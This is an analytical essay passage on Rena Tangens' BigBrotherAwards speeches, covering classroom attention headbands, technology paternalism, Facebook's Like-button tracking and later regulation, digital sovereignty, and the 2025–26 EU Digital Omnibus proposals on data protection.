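In *aufmerksamkeit im klassenzimmer*, IWM describes a project in which the Tübingen researchers set out to develop an interface that registers pupils' attention during teacher-led lessons, and to validate it in a laboratory classroom and in real ones. In another of their projects, according to IWM, a learning program adjusts the difficulty of tasks to keep each learner's mental load at the best level. Tangens explains that the program detects overload from changes in brain activity and in the pupils of the eyes.

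She calls all this "dressage", a word for training horses. Stefan Hügel, in *BigBrotherAwards 2020*, summarises her charge as "Dressur statt Bildung" (drill instead of education). She argues that the headband will condition pupils whether or not it works, because they will learn that they must concentrate or be caught. She suspects that schools would value attention mainly because a machine can seem to measure it and produce rankings, and would put learning how to learn and developing a personality second. She objects to the permanent surveillance of pupils, software that drills them, the devaluation of teachers and the commercialisation of education, but says the speech is "not a plea to ban all computers from schools".

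Three days after the ceremony, Universität Tübingen (2020) and the IWM rejected the accusations as false. They said neither institution had ever had a project aimed at the total surveillance and drilling of pupils in everyday lessons. Peter Gerjets, who led one of the research groups, argued that EEG, eye tracking and cameras help researchers understand how good teaching works. Ulrich Trautwein, an education researcher, said that many teachers give too little individual feedback and do not recognise why individual pupils or whole classes fail to learn. The purpose was to help teachers respond, especially to weaker pupils.

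Trautwein's point is serious, because a child whom the teacher overlooks gains nothing from being left unmeasured. But the reply denies an intention that few researchers would have and barely covers what a school might do with a finished attention interface. Tangens treats research and a commercial product as nearly the same thing. She also misreads the adaptive program when she says it confines people in mediocrity. Gerjets wanted tasks of intermediate difficulty for each person, so a strong pupil would get harder ones. Her complaint that pupils who sit alone at screens cannot learn from each other is fairer. The partnership had already ended by then, with an online ceremony in May 2020, according to IWM's *10-jährige Forschungskooperation zwischen dem Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien und der Universität Tübingen* (2020).

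### Technology that knows better

The 2024 award in the "Trend" category had no individual winner either. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen euphorischen Erwartungen und dystopischen Szenarien* (2024), an issue of a German magazine on computing and society, printed the award speech under the title "Technikpaternalismus", a term Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas coined in 2005. Tangens applies it to technology presented as acting for people's good, often against their will. Such technology nags people, takes decisions away from them and allows no exceptions. It may punish deviation by beeping, reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work.

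Her mildest example in the English version of *Technology Paternalism* is a kettle that beeps whenever someone lifts it and has no setting to turn this off. The kettle collects no personal data, so informational self-determination does not cover it. By 2024 her subject had become self-determination in the wider sense of making one's own decisions.

Tangens considers the convenient form of paternalism the most dangerous because people do not notice it. Her main example is a prototype smartphone without apps that Deutsche Telekom and the start-up Brain.ai presented in Barcelona in February 2024. The user asks for a flight, a hotel and a good restaurant, and the AI chooses them. Tangens asks what "good" means here. The user no longer sees the alternatives and cannot tell whether the restaurant bought its favourable reviews or paid the AI provider. The same problem arises when the user asks about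 the news before an election.

This differs from ordinary delegation. Someone who asks a friend to choose a restaurant knows the friend's tastes and can complain afterwards. Tangens' argument is convincing where the system hides its criteria or its owner profits from the choice, but she also makes the broader claim that convenience itself makes people lose abilities. Drivers who always follow satellite navigation, for example, no longer form a map in their heads. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) found some support for this. Among 50 regular drivers, those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more. Even if the effect is real, many people may reasonably accept it, as most accept that they can no longer navigate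 by the stars.

Borchers (2024), in *Big Brother Award 2024*, found the prize "somewhat cloudy" because it had no addressee. He also questioned Tangens' complaint about the loud door signals on German high-speed trains, as technical rules require operators to consider blind and deaf passengers. Tangens had anticipated this objection. She accepts the aim but quotes a representative of a Swiss organisation for blind people who finds the signals too loud, and says the EU rule requires only five decibels more than the surrounding noise. The example therefore shows a badly implemented rule that a quieter signal would fix, which is a very different problem from a phone that selects a voter's news.

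### When measurement restricts freedom

Measurement alone does not make someone less free. According to *BrainCo's FOCUS Headband*, a post on a Harvard website, the US Olympic weightlifting team adopted the same headband in 2019 to monitor its athletes' focus. An adult athlete gains information about herself if she chooses to wear it, sees her own results and can take it off. A pupil's results go to the teacher who marks her work, and she may be unable to refuse the headband. The Jinhua official said that parents had raised no objections, but a lack of objection is weaker than consent, and it came from the parents rather than the children.

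Tangens' further claim, that observation changes how people behave, goes back to the reasoning of the 1983 census judgment. Evidence supports it in some settings. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about US internet surveillance in June 2013. But those readers had a specific reason to worry, and a person walking past an air quality sensor does not. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples in an analysis of electronic monitoring at work and found no overall improvement in performance and slightly more stress. If pupils react like employees, headbands would not bring the better results that schools hope for, and Tangens would be right about the pressure but too confident that the conditioning "will surely work".

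Teachers have always watched for inattention, and Tangens fondly remembers how pupils of her generation feigned interest while thinking about something else. A teacher's glance misses a great deal and leaves no record. A device that monitored pupils every minute would take away that small freedom even if it never led to punishment. Its errors would do further harm, because a child who had been listening would have to dispute a machine's assessment of her own thoughts.

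EU law now comes close to her position on schools. The AI Act bans inferring emotions in education, and under the Commission's guidelines a school may not use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention. An attention headband that relied on AI would therefore probably be illegal in a German classroom, even if it showed the teacher only the class average, because the system would first have to assess each child. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could still decide that attention is not an emotion. The ban itself does not mention attention, and the examples of emotions in the Act's preamble are states such as happiness, anger and shame. The Act also exempts systems that serve only scientific research, and the ban does not apply to a headband that parents buy for use at home. Under the guidelines, a school may use eye tracking during an online exam to detect cheating,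 provided that the software does not also infer emotions such as anxiety.

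## Platform profiles and the demand for personal data: from Facebook in 2011 to AI training in 2026

Unlike pupils, who cannot leave a lesson to escape a headband, Facebook's users had joined voluntarily and mostly enjoyed the service. Tangens therefore had to explain what was wrong with it when she presented the company's German subsidiary with the 2011 award in the "Communication" category.

In *Facebook*, Tangens (2011) asks her audience to imagine moving into a gated community. The houses are free, the parties are good and all their friends live there. Cameras and scanners follow the residents, supposedly for their convenience, and the management analyses their messages to compute a "happiness index". Renovators turn up unannounced, and afterwards a curtain or a door is missing. The missing curtains stand for privacy settings, which Facebook had loosened step by step since 2005. Facebook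 also calculated a real happiness index, but from status updates, not private messages. Her main point is that a company makes the rules on the estate and the state has practically no influence on them.

The comparison to a gated community explains well why people stay on Facebook. A resident who moves out loses the neighbours, and every friend who joins makes it harder for the others to leave. Economists call this a network effect. But unlike a gated community, Facebook also collected data about people who had never joined.

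### How the Like button worked

In 2011 many websites displayed Facebook's "Like" button. When someone opened the site of the tabloid Bild, her browser fetched the button from Facebook's server. The request disclosed which page she was reading and included any cookie, a small file with an identifying number, that Facebook had stored in her browser earlier. Facebook could therefore record her browser's visits to this page and to every other site with the button. It could link the number to her name if she was a member, and could still recognise her browser if she was not. Facebook received this data even if she did not click the button, since a click only added that she liked the page.

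Tangens says Facebook recognised unregistered visitors by their IP address, but the cookie does this more reliably, because IP addresses change and several people may share one. She also exaggerates in calling the result a complete psychological and social profile, since Facebook saw only the pages that carried its button and had to guess the rest. But she was right about the tracking. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held an online clothes shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and transmitting it to Facebook. The shop's site sent the data whether or not visitors had a Facebook account or clicked the button.

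Tangens rejects the defence that Facebook's members had agreed to its terms. She objects that the text had more than 50,000 characters, longer than the US constitution, and hid unpleasant facts in its sheer volume. At roughly 8,000 English words, it would take half an hour to read. Length alone is a weak objection, because a shorter text would remove it. Her better points are that the company kept changing the policy after people had accepted it, and that no setting let them hide anything from Facebook itself. The "Friend Finder" also imported members' address books, and through the iPhone app it took phone numbers, birthdays and personal notes, although a member can't consent on behalf of everyone in her address book.

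### Which claims held up

Most of what Tangens said about Facebook's handling of data proved accurate. Later in 2011, the Austrian law student Max Schrems obtained his own file from the company. It ran to more than a thousand printed pages, and he filed 22 complaints with the Irish data protection commissioner, according to Schneier (2011) in *Discovering What Facebook Knows About You*. That November, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Facebook had made users' private information public without warning them, and Facebook settled. Tangens had also mentioned a lawsuit by the consumer federation vzbv over the Friend Finder. The federation won in 2016, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the invitation emails to people without an account were unlawful advertising.

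Her passage on the intelligence agencies is much weaker. She notes that Jim Breyer, a Facebook board member, had chaired an association of venture capitalists. His predecessor there, she says, was Gilman Louie, who founded In-Q-Tel, a company that invests for the CIA. She concedes that this "may be a weak link", then adds that Howard Cox of Greylock Partners, another investor in Facebook, sat on In-Q-Tel's board. Investors in the same industry often know each other, and none of these connections shows that anyone passed data to an agency. Nor do the political views of the investor Peter Thiel, which she describes at length.

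Her suspicion about access was nevertheless largely right. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Facebook among the companies from which the US National Security Agency obtained data, although Facebook denied giving it direct access to its servers. The agency relied on a US statute that obliges American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The statute applies regardless of who has invested in the company, so Tangens' argument did not need the network of acquaintances. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the agreement that companies were using to transfer data to the United States, in a case that Schrems had brought over Facebook.

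### Her three remedies

The German consumer minister, Ilse Aigner, responded to Facebook by publicly closing her account. Tangens calls this a capitulation and says a minister should govern. Tangens proposes regulating Facebook's quasi-monopoly and enforcing the rules, funding research on decentralised alternatives, and developing business models for social networks that do not depend on marketing personal data.

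Regulation has achieved the most. In 2019 Germany's competition authority prohibited Facebook from merging data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites with users' accounts unless they freely agreed. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that people can in principle give valid consent to a dominant company, but that its dominance matters in judging whether they were free to refuse. The ruling supports the link Tangens drew between monopoly and empty consent. Facebook's parent company, Meta, did not withdraw its appeal against the prohibition until 2024, 13 years after the speech. Her claim that the state had practically no influence was too pessimistic, but such slow enforcement does little for people whose data the company already holds.

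The other two remedies have had mixed results. Networks such as Mastodon let independent operators exchange posts, much as the bulletin boards of Tangens' youth exchanged messages, but they remain far smaller than Facebook because most people's friends are elsewhere. Meta has sold Europeans a subscription without advertising since 2023, though it still collects and holds subscribers' data. Her own bulletin board also charged a monthly fee, but its operators could not read private mail.

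### From data collection to digital sovereignty

In October 2025 Tangens presented an award to the phrase "cutting bureaucracy" in the category "Was mich wirklich wütend macht" (What makes me really angry), and FIfF-Kommunikation (2025) printed the speech under that title. The jury's summary in BigBrotherAwards' *Winners* calls deregulation "a poisoned word" because it suggests a simpler life for citizens but hides a very different development.

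In *Data protection over the long haul*, Borchers reports that the award was aimed at companies that attack data protection, environmental rules, consumer protection and supply chain law in the name of cutting bureaucracy. Tangens cited the United States as a warning, because its government was dismantling whole agencies on the same grounds. She then called for digital sovereignty, meaning that Europe should control the technology it depends on. "We have to get serious about digital sovereignty!" she said, and urged federal authorities, schools, universities, public utilities, associations and companies to leave Microsoft, Google and Amazon as quickly as possible.

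The Facebook case helps explain how an argument about data collection leads there. If US law can compel an American company to disclose data, European data protection rules cannot fully protect what the company stores. Citizens also have no say in which software their tax office or school uses, so they cannot be said to have agreed to it. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

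Leaving is harder than the slogan makes it sound. Munich moved about 15,000 municipal computers to the free operating system Linux, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows. The state of Schleswig-Holstein is now attempting a similar change and has moved its administration's email to open-source software. Meeting the demand would also leave some of the profiling Tangens criticises in place, because SCHUFA, Precire and the insurers with their secret points scale were all German. A European cloud would protect the insurers' customers from American orders, but it would not remove the student with 60 points from the database.

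### Who spoke in 2026, and what Tangens has said about generative AI

In September 2026, the jury returned to deregulation and gave the European Commission an award for the Digital Omnibus. Tangens was one of the jurors, but that alone does not make the award speech hers. fxneumann (2026) reports in *So antwortet die Nordkirche auf ihren Big Brother Award* that Thilo Weichert spoke about the Northern Protestant Church, which requires its parishes to use Microsoft 365. According to Scheibchen (2026), in *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar*, Elisabeth Niekrenz criticised two optician chains for selling Meta's camera glasses.

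If each juror gave one speech, as is usual, Tangens, Frank Rosengart and the guest speaker Ralf Bendrath gave the remaining three, on the Omnibus, Deutsche Telekom's planned merger with its US subsidiary, and the interior minister's plan to make the tax number a universal personal identifier. Bendrath probably spoke about the Omnibus, because he advises the Greens in the European Parliament on data protection and had already attacked the package in *Throwing your rights under the Omnibus*, a talk with the campaigner Thomas Lohninger. Tangens would then have spoken about either Telekom or the tax number.

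It is also easy to credit Tangens with other people's views on generative AI, which produces text or images. Rosengart, not Tangens, gave the 2025 speech criticising Google for installing its assistant Gemini on Android phones through an update. Tangens discussed an AI assistant in her 2024 speech on technology paternalism, but her objection to its hidden criteria concerns what the assistant does for its user, not whether a developer may train a model on people's posts without asking them.

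Tangens' older forum essay bears indirectly on AI training. She argued there that people cannot take data back and that harmless details can acquire a new meaning later. Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe in May 2025, after the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's application to stop it. Someone who posted publicly in 2011 could hardly have foreseen this use.

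### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission published the package on 19 November 2025. The part that amends the GDPR is separate from the part that postpones the AI Act's rules on hiring. In February, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, noted that Parliament and the Council were discussing the changes. In July, the Commission was still answering comments from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states. The GDPR part was still a proposal when the jury gave its award in September.

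Its most fundamental change is to the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, information is not personal data for a company that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if a later recipient could identify them. For example, an advertising company might hold a list of pages that browser number 4711 has visited, while only another company can connect the number to a name. The GDPR's duties would then not apply to the advertising company. The Commission presents this as a clarification of existing case law, and the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal for everyone who receives them.

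The European data protection authorities replied in a joint opinion that the text goes well beyond the case law, and urged legislators not to adopt it. Whether data is personal depends largely on what counts as identifying someone. In 2011, Facebook had no name on record for the visitor without an account, but it could still recognise her. The GDPR's definition of personal data mentions online identifiers, which supports treating her data as personal, but the proposed text would give a company a new argument against doing so.

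The proposal also states that developers may rely on a "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI. This existing legal basis requires no consent, but the company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026* (anubis, 2026) emphasises the missing consent, but the change is smaller than it appears. The European authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training in some cases, and the Cologne court accepted it for Meta.

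The Commission's text adds safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. Developers would have to avoid collecting sensitive data, such as details of health or religion, and remove any they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's answers. The right to object does little for people who don't know that a company has their data, such as someone named in a stranger's post. Removing a person's influence from a model after training is also difficult.

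The proposal would turn Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions are largely the same, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A loan applicant, for example, could no longer challenge a bank's automated decision on the ground that an employee could have assessed the application. Applicants would keep their existing safeguards.

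The Commission, quoted in Digiday's *The EU’s Digital Omnibus offers relief for ad tech*, argues that simpler rules will make the European economy "more competitive and more prosperous". Companies that train AI want to know in advance whether they may use data, and national authorities have not always given the same answer. Some changes would also help users. People could refuse cookies once in their browser and websites would have to respect that, which would deal with the 50,000 characters better than another banner. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, acknowledges some positive simplifications in BlnBDI's *Europäische Datenschutzbehörden kritisieren Pläne der EU-Kommission für Änderungen an den Datenschutzvorschriften* (2026) but joins the criticism of the rest.

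The consumer federation vzbv warns in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the package puts consumers' trust at risk, and calls for clearer rules and for keeping the present level of data protection. In a survey it commissioned, more than eight in ten consumers said that trusting a company with their data was important when deciding whether to use an offer. Campaigners see the influence of large technology companies in the text of the package. According to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from 113 million euros in 2023 to 151 million in 2025, and the Commission adopted several of the industry's main demands. The spending shows how much the industry cared about the rules, but officials may also have found some of its arguments convincing.

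*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, gives some support to Tangens' suspicion of the word "bureaucracy" by distinguishing the package's administrative simplifications from its more substantive changes. A single form for reporting data breaches would save companies work without taking any rights away from the people whose data they hold. A narrower definition of personal data would also save work, but partly by ending those people's right to see what a company holds about them.
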